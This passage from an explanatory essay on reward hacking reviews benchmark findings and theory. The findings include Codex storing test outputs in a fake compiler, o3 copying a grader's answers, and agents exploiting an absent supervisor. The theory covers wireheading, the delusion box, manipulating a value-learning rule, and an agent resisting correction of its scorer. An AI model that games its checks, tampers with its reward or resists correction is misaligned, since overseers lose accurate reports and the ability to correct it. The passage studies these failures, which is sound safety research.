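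In Riverraid, one flawed reward favored staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of capability. In another version of Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward but left the flawed one about the same. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In these last two cases, the extra capability changed how the agents reached their score without raising it.

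These agents learned by trial and error, without a world model, so they show what selection can do when the agent doesn't predict the evaluator. Some of the failures are also debatable. The agent with the larger network gave the diabetes patient more insulin, which lowered the health risk but raised the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as low cost, though many patients would disagree.

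### Four kinds of capability

The Riverraid and traffic results differ partly because "capability" covers several abilities. A larger network may improve all of them at once. Four matter most here:

- *Model accuracy* is how well the planner predicts what its actions will do.
- *Search budget* is how much it searches before it acts.
- *Grasp of the task* is how well it understands what people want and how well it can do the work.
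- *Knowledge of the evaluator* is how well it predicts what the evaluator will see and reward. It is really part of the world model, but it can raise the planner's score without making the planner any better at the work.

Their likely effects on the two errors are different:

| What improves | Planner's error (P − A) | Evaluator's error (A − W) |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Shrinks | Grows or shrinks, depending on which plan now ranks first |
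| Search budget | Often grows with a learned model, but can shrink with an exact one | Grows if bad plans get the highest scores |
| Grasp of the task | Little direct effect | Shrinks if good work now scores higher than the exploit |
| Knowledge of the evaluator | Shrinks | Grows if the planner uses it to get away with bad plans |

Getting better at a task can make honest work score higher than deception. In the earlier three-plan example, the robot with a correct map hid the dirt because that scored 8 and honest cleaning scored 7. If it becomes better at cleaning, so that honest cleaning by the usual route earns 9 points from both the inspector and the owner, it will clean the floor, even though the inspection hasn't changed and the robot still cares only about its score. If the owner later moves to a bigger house where honest cleaning earns only 6 points, the robot will go back to hiding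 the dirt.

### Better programmers and longer searches

Programming agents offer a good test of both skill and search. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave them 30 large tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task includes a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. The agent can run these tests and revise its program repeatedly.

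A held-out set, averaging 93 tests, checks whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might combine two tables, another might group rows and a third might filter the groups. A held-out test does all three in a single query. The held-out tests check only what the specification requires, and a reference program for each task passes both the visible and the held-out tests.

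The visible pass rate is the awarded score A, and the held-out pass rate estimates W. The study calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, although no gap reached zero. When every model scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is little more than the share of held-out tests that the program fails, so a smaller gap mainly means that stronger models write better programs. The smaller gaps are therefore only limited evidence against the claim that capability makes evaluator exploitation worse. They show that a better grasp of the task can bring A and W closer together, but not how those models would behave if an exploit scored much higher than their honest work.

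Capable agents had large gaps too. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points across the study's three search methods.

The gap also tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Even so, if developers give better models bigger projects, the gaps could stay as large as before.

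Zhao and colleagues compared three methods to see what longer searches do. The first builds a tree of program versions and keeps extending the one with the best visible score. The second repeatedly revises a single version. The third does the same but keeps the best version so far. None of them reliably closed the gap as the search went on. With the first two methods, the typical gap grew late in the search. With the third, it stayed flatter but never reached zero. The most severe gaps persisted throughout and often grew. The best method depended on the agent. The tree produced the highest held-out score for OpenAI's Codex but the largest gap for the open-source agent OpenCode.

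An earlier study by the same group, in the same paper, found a steeper trend. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The share of failures, where a program ran faster on its own but did not speed up the larger system that used it, rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of the rise may come from tasks where the agent hadn't found any speed-up after 10 steps, which therefore couldn't yet count as failures.

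### How much of the gap is exploitation?

The clearest case of exploitation in SpecBench comes from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

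Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The tree search chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The evaluator's error caused the choice, so this was exploitation. A shorter search might have stopped at the real compiler.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, an agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had written separate code for each feature, and these pieces couldn't share information when a query needed several features. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. If it had no better version to choose from, the tests overrated its program but didn't lead it to prefer a worse one. The gap between visible and held-out scores therefore measures evaluator error,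 only some of which is exploitation.

In one experiment that helps to tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. For one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work but had lacked the feedback. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed. In those cases, the main obstacle was probably the difficulty of combining the features rather than missing feedback.

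Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as programs that use the same variable name twice where the language forbids it. Its developers had relied on a large test set containing only valid programs. This gap in the tests could affect the result even if neither the agent nor its supervisors exploited it.

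### Skill, training and difficulty

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines how agents reach their results. Its tasks involve several steps of realistic computer work, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and allow shortcuts. A program records every command and flags six kinds of exploit, including reading answers meant for the grader, altering the scoring code and faking an earlier step. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to find certain entries in a large log. It found the grader's precomputed answers in a file and copied them.

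The copied answers were correct, so anyone who wanted only the list got it. Thaman therefore reports exploits separately from success. A high exploit rate doesn't necessarily mean a large gap between A and W. The rate measures how often an agent takes a route that would fail if the shortcut led to a wrong answer.

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% and correlated only weakly with their task success rates (about 0.26). Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%.

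Training made more difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero 13.9%. The rest of their later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap. But at all four companies in the study, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited more, which is what selection would produce.

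Thaman also tested harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but needed about twice as much honest work (a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12). Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although an increase that small in a single model could be chance. An agent seems more likely to take a shortcut when the honest route is hard for it. A more skilled agent would then exploit less on today's tasks, but might exploit just as much once people give it harder ones.

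When Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four, and jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data, and Thaman thinks this explains the jump. If so, these agents didn't need to predict their score precisely to start exploiting. Not knowing whether honest work would pass may have made a shortcut more attractive.

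### Small worlds with two scores

Most of the grid puzzles that Çağatan and Zhao adapted have a visible score for the agent and a hidden score for what the designers wanted, which lets researchers compare skill and training directly. In Boat Race, the agent earns visible points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. An agent can collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao told the models which actions they could take, but not the aim.

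Without any training on the puzzle, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth and had an average hidden score of about 13. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts, worked out that it was on a track and completed laps. Its hidden score was 48, close to the maximum, and it earned 24 visible points to GPT-5-mini's 9. GPT-5-mini's loop was therefore a poor plan even by the flawed visible score, and better planning would have raised both scores. When GPT-5-mini spent more effort on reasoning, its hidden score rose to about 21.

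The researchers also tested a version of the Qwen model that doesn't reason at length. Its hidden score was −9, but rose to 22 when they told it to complete laps. Much of the failure therefore came from not knowing the aim, but the reasoning model still did far better without being told.

Çağatan and Zhao found a different effect when they trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores and showed no gap of this kind. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 visible points in Boat Race by going back and forth, but their hidden scores were near zero.

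In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut through a forbidden square and loses visible points for it only when a supervisor is present. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a visible score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model had scores of about 40 and 25, although its training stopped early because of the cost. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower for the larger model, but by these rounded figures it is about 15 points for both. The larger model better met the designers' goal but still exploited the supervisor's absence.

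The researchers attribute these failures to too little exploration. The models are good enough to find a rewarding shortcut almost immediately, and training reinforces it before they have tried the alternatives. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Some of the trained models never discovered how much a better route would have earned, so they may have been fooling themselves as well as their evaluator.

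A more accurate world model could also remove good behaviour that depends on a mistake. One puzzle has a square where the agent may be shut down, and a safe agent doesn't try to avoid the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score there because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked into it. If it had understood what the square does, it might have gone round it.

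### Evidence about knowledge of the evaluator

None of these experiments varied how much an agent knew about its evaluator while keeping its other abilities the same. The argument depends most on this knowledge, because it makes the planner's predicted scores more accurate and its exploits harder to catch. Some agents seem to look for it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a security test seemed to focus mainly on learning how the test scored them.

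*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence that AI systems tend towards reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Only two of the studies dealt with reward hacking, and both found it at low rates in artificial settings. Newer and more capable systems may behave differently.

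A direct test would give copies of one model accurate, false or no information about how their evaluator works, then compare the plans they choose. If accurate information raised A and lowered W, the cause would be knowledge of the evaluator rather than greater skill. If it raised both, the agents would be using the information to find out what people want.

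## Agents that judge their own plans

Many planning agents contain their own evaluator. They score each rollout with their own value function or reward predictor, and nobody else looks at the plan before they act. Such an agent doesn't need to find out how its evaluator works, because it can run the evaluator on any plan. When it picks a bad plan because its scoring is wrong, it may seem to have fooled both itself and its evaluator.

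The two errors are still distinct, but separating them takes more care. An agent that can change its own program may also change its evaluator, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans to satisfy the current evaluator or the future one.

### One scorer, two ways to use it

Suppose the cleaning robot carries a *scorer*, a program that rates the state of the floor from 0 to 10. The robot knows how to rewrite this program, and it compares two plans:

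| Plan | Predicted state of the house | Score the scorer will then output | Score the present scorer gives that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | Clean floor, same scorer | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the scorer | Dirty floor, scorer that always outputs 10 | 10 | 1 |

A *reward maximizer* uses the third column. It predicts the reward it will receive and picks the plan that brings the most. An *observation-utility agent* uses the last column. It scores imagined futures with its present utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible future according to how good it is. With the same accurate world model, the two agents reason as follows:

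1. Both roll the rewriting plan forward. They correctly predict that the floor will stay dirty and that the scorer will output 10.
2. The reward maximizer counts the 10, because it will receive it. The observation-utility agent applies its present scorer to a dirty floor and gets 1. It also predicts the future 10, but the present scorer gives no points for that.
3. Both predict a score of 8 for cleaning.
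4. The reward maximizer rewrites the scorer, and the observation-utility agent cleans the floor.

Neither robot has fooled itself. The reward maximizer predicts a reward of 10 and receives 10, but the floor is worth only 1 to the owner, so the evaluator's error accounts for the whole 9-point difference. This evaluator was accurate until the planner changed it, whereas the inspector who never looked under the rug had a blind spot from the start.

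Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent takes control of the source of its reward instead of doing what its designers meant to reward. The name alludes to wires in the brain. In experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, rats repeatedly pressed a lever that stimulated parts of their own brains.

Abram Demski argues in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that designers who try to penalise every attempt to tamper with the scorer would have to think of every method in advance, while the agent keeps getting smarter and the penalties stay the same. If the agent instead scores possible futures with its present utility function, it has no reason to tamper, so these penalties become unnecessary.

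A reward maximizer does not always tamper, even when it can. Suppose rewriting the scorer takes three steps, during which the robot earns nothing, and then brings 10 points per step. Cleaning brings 8 points per step from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewriting is worth 72.9 and cleaning 80, so the robot cleans. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewriting is worth about 970 and cleaning 800, so the robot rewrites the scorer. A longer effective horizon favors tampering because the robot has more time to make up for the points it loses during the rewrite.

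The observation-utility agent has a drawback too, because it protects a bad scorer as effectively as a good one. Suppose the robot's present scorer ignores dirt under the rug, and the owner wants to install a better one. The robot predicts that with the new scorer it would spend part of its time cleaning under the rug and leave the open floor slightly less clean. Its present scorer gives that future a lower score, so the robot has a reason to resist the correction.

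The comparison draws heavily on Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). The paper argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that very intelligent agents of this kind would often work against people.

Many reinforcement learning agents do not fit that description. Many training methods use reward to change the agent's network without requiring the agent to predict reward or aim for it. A model-free robot, for example, does not plan to raise its reward, let alone to rewrite its scorer.

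Some researchers therefore think that the timing of rewards matters at least as much as the behavior being rewarded. A robot that comes to value clean floors before it learns how its training works may later use that knowledge to preserve its aim, for example by switching off its own learning. Others doubt that timing matters so much, because they think a large network may contain many candidate aims from the start, and training strengthens the ones that fit the rewards, in whatever order the rewards arrive. If so, feedback could still teach the robot to aim for floors that look clean, whether or not they are.

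### The delusion box

An agent that judges the future with its present scorer has a reason to leave the scorer alone, but no reason to leave alone the information that goes into it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau explore this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. At every step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the program can replace any observation with another.

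The agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical planner that considers every computable world consistent with its observations. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so it shows what an aim leads to when nothing else holds the agent back. Ring and Orseau compare four aims:

- The *reward-seeking* agent receives its reward as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
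- The *goal-seeking* agent gets its utility once its observations show that it has reached its goal, and sooner is better. It programs the box to show exactly that.
- The *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something easy to predict.
- The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

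Let p be the probability the reward-seeking agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, it would earn if it had the box but didn't use it. Using the box earns the agent at least p per step on average, while leaving it alone earns at most pr + (1 − p), because the reward in a world without a box can't exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5.

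The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence that faking its observations will work. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the necessary observations takes three, a chance of success above 1 in 128 is enough for it to choose faking.

"Delusion" is a misleading word for what happens when these agents plan. The goal-seeking agent correctly predicts that the box will show it a goal it has not reached. It may have no accurate information afterwards, but its world model was accurate when it chose that future. An agent that foresees being fooled and plans for it is exploiting an evaluator based only on observations, which is different from the robot's mistake at the locked door.

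The goal-seeking agent also has a fixed utility function, which it applies to every imagined future. It would gain nothing by rewriting the function, but it still uses the box. A utility function could in principle also depend on the agent's actions, and give a low score to any future in which the agent programs the box. But the designers would then have to recognise every action that amounts to faking an observation.

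An agent that takes over its reward may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also analyze agents whose code the environment can alter. In the special case where the only possible replacement is a simple program that always sets its reward to zero, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Once the delusion box gives the agent the maximum reward, only losing its code can lower that reward. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their results informally, but they think this conclusion extends beyond the special case. The reference article *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

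### Scoring the world instead of the camera

One remedy is to apply the utility function to the predicted state of the world instead of the predicted observations. A robot that scores predicted camera images gives the highest score to a plan for covering the lens with a photograph of a clean floor. If it scored the predicted state of the floor instead, it would give that plan a low score, because its world model predicts that the lens will be covered and the floor will still be dirty.

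In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. The approach requires an accurate world model, but Hibbard says agents with inaccurate models have much simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

That mistake hurts the planner who makes it, but other mistakes don't lower the score the agent gives itself. Suppose a robot's world model treats dirt as gone once it is under the rug. The robot predicts a clean floor and scores the plan at 10. Afterwards, it uses the same faulty model to judge the state of the house and gives itself another 10. If the present scorer would give the actual floor only 2, P − A is 8, but the robot has no record of this gap.

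The surprise test therefore stops working when an agent scores its own results. If the predicted and awarded scores come from the same world model, their agreement means little. The developers need someone other than the agent to describe the actual result, and they can then run that description through the agent's scorer.

### The easy and the hard problem

Demski calls tampering with the source of reward the *easy problem* of wireheading, because an observation-utility agent has no reason to do it. This solution assumes the designers can write down a utility function and put it inside the agent. For many tasks they can't, because the standard exists only in people's heads. The *hard problem* is to build an agent that tries to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy.

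Dewey's proposal is the *value learner*, an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from evidence. *Value learners & wireheading* explains how it chooses. The agent considers every possible history h of its future actions and observations. It scores each history with all the candidate utility functions U, weighted by how probable each would be if that history happened:

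score of an action = Σ over h of P(h | action) × Σ over U of P(U | h) × U(h)

In the article's example, a drone has to deliver a sandwich to its owner, who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, delivery to the right place is worth 10 at work and 6 at home (where the sandwich arrives cold), and delivery to the wrong place is worth nothing. Flying straight to the workplace is worth 5 on average, and flying straight home is worth 3. Checking the owner's calendar first is worth half of 10 plus half of 6, or 8, so the drone checks. It looks for information about what its owner wants because that raises its expected score.

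But suppose the drone can also edit the calendar. If its updating rule trusts every calendar entry, writing "at work" makes the utility function for work certain, and the plan is worth 10. The drone edits the calendar and flies to the workplace, regardless of where the owner is. The mistake is in part of its evaluator, the rule that turns evidence into a utility function. The drone hasn't fooled itself, because it may know that it wrote the entry.

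With a sound rule, an entry the drone wrote itself would not count as evidence. The probability of "at work" would stay at 50%, and the edit would be worth no more than flying there directly. In general, an agent can manipulate its rule for learning values if it can raise the average probability it expects to give to a convenient utility function.

A sound rule is hard to find when the evidence comes from people. An agent can influence what people say they want by informing them, persuading them, tiring them out or frightening them. A designer who wants to rule out manipulation has to say which of these influences are legitimate. As Demski notes, definitions of how much a person likes a plan are usually open to manipulation too.

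The easy problem can also turn into the hard one if an agent can't calculate its own utility function. For example, an AI might have to do what an ideal version of human society would decide. It can't simulate such a society, so it has to reason about what the society would do. It might conclude that the society would study the real world in a simulation that contains an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could take control of the society's decisions, the AI could in effect choose its own utility function, and one that is easy to satisfy would score highest. One answer is to have the AI ignore any influence it has on how its aims are defined and count only its effects on the real world. It isn't clear how to do the same when the standard comes from real people, because they are part of the world the AI acts on.

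### A bridge on a screen

Demski's bridge-building scenario shows how hard it is to define a goal from examples. The designers train a classifier to tell successful bridge-building from everything else, using many cases of each. The classifier then scores the agent's plans or results. If the classifier works on camera images, the agent can get a perfect score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera.

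The designers can add examples of a television in front of the camera and label them as failures. But they can't foresee every trick, especially if the agent keeps learning after the classifier's training ends. An agent that scores possible futures with its current classifier has no reason to rewrite it, but the video fools that classifier without any changes to it.

The next step is to have the system learn a separate world model, solely to predict accurately, and train the classifier on that model's states. If the agent thinks of a new trick with a screen, its world model represents a screen and no bridge. The classifier may then reject the plan for the right reason, even though the trick wasn't in the training examples. If the system later changes how it describes the physical world, it can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

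This version fails because people labelled the examples, so the classifier might learn "this is one of the situations that people labelled as a bridge" instead of "a bridge stands here". If the labels are all correct, both rules fit the examples perfectly. If people mislabelled 3 examples out of 1,000, the intended rule matches 997 of the labels and the rule about labels matches all 1,000. The designers can't fix this with more negative examples, because to count against the rule about labels, an example would have to be labelled both "bridge" and "not a bridge".

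In a comment on Demski's post, a reader suggests that an agent that has learned to produce whatever makes people apply the label might create images that overwhelm human judgment. This resembles the problem of the human simulator in the vault example, which reports what people would believe instead of what the world model contains.

Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, including worlds where a bridge stands but nobody is there to label it. The intended rule and the rule about labels give different answers in those worlds. But people can judge such cases only if the system can describe its model of the world in terms they understand, which Demski says raises a whole set of problems of its own.

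### Counterfeit money

An agent that scores states of the world can know every relevant fact and still let its designers down. Suppose designers train an agent to acquire a million dollars, and its evaluator ends up giving the same score to a room full of counterfeit notes as to a room full of real ones. The agent considers three plans:

- It could alter its own memory so that it believes it has the money. Its world model predicts an empty room and a false belief, so the plan scores 0.
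- It could print counterfeit notes. Its world model correctly predicts a room full of fakes, and its evaluator gives that room 10.
- It could earn the money, which also scores 10 but takes longer.

If the agent prints the notes, it has not been fooled. P and A are both 10, because the evaluator gives the actual notes the score the agent predicted. W is 0, because the designers wanted real money. To the agent, the plan looks like a clever way to get what it values.

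A different agent might value only real money but buy a suitcase of counterfeit notes from a dealer, believing them genuine. Its P is 10 and its A is 0, since its own evaluator would score the notes 0 if given the facts. Both agents end up with fake notes, and someone who saw only the notes could not tell which error had occurred.

The simplest way to tell the two kinds of agent apart is to show each one proof that the notes are fake. The buyer will want its money back and choose another dealer next time. The printer already knew they were fake, so the proof gives it no reason to change its plans. More accurate information changes the plans of an agent that has fooled itself, but it need not change the plans of an agent whose evaluator differs from its designers' standard.

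The three places where an agent can apply its scorer differ in which tricks pay:

| What the agent scores | Rewriting the scorer | Playing the camera a video | Making something the scorer wrongly values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Predicted camera images, with its present scorer | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| Predicted states of the world, with its present scorer | Does not pay | Pays only if the world model mistakes the video for the real thing | Pays |

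Researchers disagree about how likely the counterfeiting case is. Sceptics point out that the agent's world model has to represent counterfeiting well enough for the agent to plan it, while the evaluator, which takes that same model's states as input, has to fail to distinguish counterfeit money from real money. They add that training would have taught the agent to produce plans that lead to real money, and forging money takes quite different steps from earning it.

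The reply is that a capable agent generalises, so if it can think of opening a printing shop, it can also think of printing banknotes. An evaluator trained without examples of counterfeiting has not been taught to give that plan a low score. Much depends on whether the evaluator keeps learning as the world model improves or stays fixed.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

An agent could also be a *grader-optimizer*, which means its final aim is to get high evaluations for its plans, not to achieve the thing those evaluations are about. The grader can be a real person, a network or a judge that exists only as a model inside the agent. Some researchers consider this a fundamentally bad way to build an AI, and they explain why with a story about two children.

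Suppose a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and she can give him any motivation she likes. One option is *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well. Another is *evaluation-child*, who cares about choosing plans that his mother would rate highly for hard work and good behaviour. Evaluation-child has a model of her in his head and picks the plan that the model rates highest.

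At first, the two behave alike. As evaluation-child gets to know his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. If he became far more intelligent than his mother, he might find a sequence of blackboard scribbles that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and he would then have no reason to work at all.

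Value-child may misjudge a plan too, but he has no reason to look for plans he will misjudge. An error that makes a lazy day look hard-working would lead him to work less, which he doesn't want. The same error would help evaluation-child, because he wants his plans to be rated highly. The researchers conclude that only evaluation-child seeks out errors in his evaluator, so he faces the full optimizer's curse.

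They add that simplifying the goal doesn't help, because even a grader for planting flowers or petting dogs has to avoid being fooled by any plan that a very intelligent agent can think of. Making the grader more intelligent along with the agent may not be enough either. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but that advantage may disappear when the agent knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it.

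### Does every planner optimize a grader?

Critics replied that any planner that compares plans has to evaluate them. Value-child also imagines several ways to spend the day and picks the one that looks best. If that makes him a grader-optimizer, the argument against grader-optimizers applies to every agent that plans by comparing plans.

The argument's proponents later clarified that they objected only to agents that mainly or solely optimize a grader's output. A man who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is not a grader-optimizer, because the term describes someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. Suppose a plan would lead to a dull day but would make anyone who considered it expect a wonderful one. The first man would avoid it if he knew about this effect, while the grader-optimizer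 would welcome it.

An ordinary planner always carries out the plan with the highest predicted score, P, but it does not aim to have high predictions. Suppose someone offers to edit the cleaning robot's map so that it shows every door in the house as open. An ordinary planner predicts that it would run into locked doors if it used the edited map, so it declines. An agent whose final aim was a high P would accept, because it would predict higher scores for all its plans from then on. Such an agent loses nothing by holding a false belief, so the first premise of the argument about capability, that planners have a reason to correct their false beliefs, does not apply to it.

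None of the planners described earlier has this aim. They compare rollouts, whose scores depend on what they predict about the world. An agent that wants a high A from an outside judge is much easier to imagine, and the assistant that stole a restaurant reservation is close to being one. That agent exploits only its judge and still wants an accurate model of the world. The term "grader-optimizer" covers both aims, which may be one reason the dispute has been hard to settle. Some proponents also admit that they find it easier to give examples of the distinction than to define it exactly.

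### Is an agent with its own values safer?

Another reply is that the mother may give value-child slightly wrong values. He might come to value difficult work for its own sake, take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, someone who trains an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, or any clear, pretty stone. The AI would then fill its factories with pictures or quartz, and the people who wanted diamonds would be just as badly off as if it had tricked an evaluator.

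The difference between W and what the agent pursues matters as much to those designers as before. They have only moved the faulty standard from a separate grader into the agent's own values. If we count the designers as part of the system, the agent in both designs searches for whatever scores well by a standard that may be wrong.

The proponents answer that grader-optimization adds a step that can go wrong. The designers have to make the agent care about the grader's evaluations and also build a grader that no plan can mislead. With direct values, they only have to make the agent care about diamonds. In the proponents' view, the agent doesn't need a perfect concept of a diamond, just as parents can love their children without an exact definition of love.

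But two small errors can do less damage than one large one, so the number of steps alone doesn't show which approach is better. An outside grader also has the advantage that the designers can improve it after training. A grader that is uncertain whether people would prefer diamonds or sapphires can give its highest score to a plan that helps them decide, while an agent that already values diamonds for their own sake has no reason to wait for the answer. Both sides agree that human evaluations can help train an agent to hold good values, but they disagree about what the finished agent should aim for.

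### What reflection changes

An agent that can reflect on its own evaluator may try to avoid that evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a diamond-making AI finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. A careful AI would study the question before converting its factories, to avoid making millions of stones it doesn't value. But its search for efficiency has still led it to borderline cases of its concept of a diamond, where mistakes are most likely.

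According to the critics, a reflective grader-optimizer would take similar care. An agent that wants the experience of owning many diamonds might consider putting electrodes in its brain, but first investigate whether it would still be the same being afterwards. It would be guarding against errors as judged by its own standard, although it would have no interest in making actual diamonds. Reflection therefore makes an agent better at pursuing its standard, whatever that standard is. It helps the buyer who values real money avoid counterfeit notes, but it gives the printer no reason to stop making them.

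Reflection can also change how an agent searches. An agent that knows about the optimizer's curse can predict that scoring every conceivable plan would turn up one that its evaluator badly overrates, so it can decide to consider only a few plans of kinds that have worked before. People planning a trip to the shops usually compare perhaps three plans, and they spend most of their effort thinking of sensible ones.

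The source of the candidates matters, as an example with images shows. Suppose a program that has learned to generate realistic faces produces 10,000 images, and someone keeps the five that a face detector scores highest. Those five will probably still show faces. If a program instead adjusts individual pixels to get the highest possible score from the same detector, it may produce a meaningless pattern. The first search rarely reaches the images on which the detector fails. Dream-MPC, the planner that slightly adjusts plans from a learned policy, has a similarly narrow search.

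A narrow search may also miss the best plans. Some researchers worry that an AI that searches narrowly would lose to a competitor that searches more widely. Others expect the wider search to waste effort, because the agent has to defend its evaluator against the misleading plans it finds.

People are the obvious test case for an agent that has its own values and compares only a few plans, and people are often fooled by their own ideas. They start cults, join financial manias and devote their lives to theories that turn out to be empty, usually without wanting to be deceived. Defenders of value-child reply that others often cause such errors, for example a swindler or a movement that has spent many years refining its message to win converts. They never claimed that value-child would be safe from manipulation by other people.

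That covers only some of the cases. Many founders of strange doctrines seem to have sincerely looked for answers to hard questions, and they were the first to believe what they found. An AI that thinks as much as a whole society will also consider as many ideas, so it may come across errors in its own judgment about as often as a society does, even if it never looks for them.

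## What the comparison with model-based reinforcement learning gets right and wrong

Researchers say that a planner "exploits" its world model when it benefits from the model's errors, and that it "exploits" a flawed reward when it benefits from the flaws. The phrase "model exploitation" became common after the Doom experiment, in which a controller made fireballs vanish from its simulation. The shared verb suggests a single problem, and the two failures look almost alike mathematically. But the mathematics compares only how two scores rank a set of policies, which leaves out much of what matters when a plan goes wrong.

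### One definition, used twice

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Let J(π) be the discounted total reward that a policy π earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

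where J₁ uses the first reward and J₂ the second. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the two inequalities but redefines J₁ as a policy's return in the real world and J₂ as the return it would get if the world model were right.

| | Hackable rewards | Exploitable world models |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How the world responds to actions | The reward |
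| What differs | The reward | How the world responds to actions |
| What counts as a fault | Two policies change places | Two policies change places |

Suppose the owner of the house values each clean room at 1 point. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. Now suppose the reward is right, but the robot's map shows the bedroom and kitchen doors as open when both are locked. The robot predicts 2 points for cleaning those two rooms and 1 for cleaning the attic, but it would earn 0 and 1. In both cases, the worse plan gets the higher score.

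A simplified reward can be safe. Suppose the robot's only plans are the eight possible sets of rooms, and the reward counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen. This reward sometimes treats two plans as equal when the owner prefers one, but it never favours the plan the owner likes less.

### Why reversals are almost unavoidable

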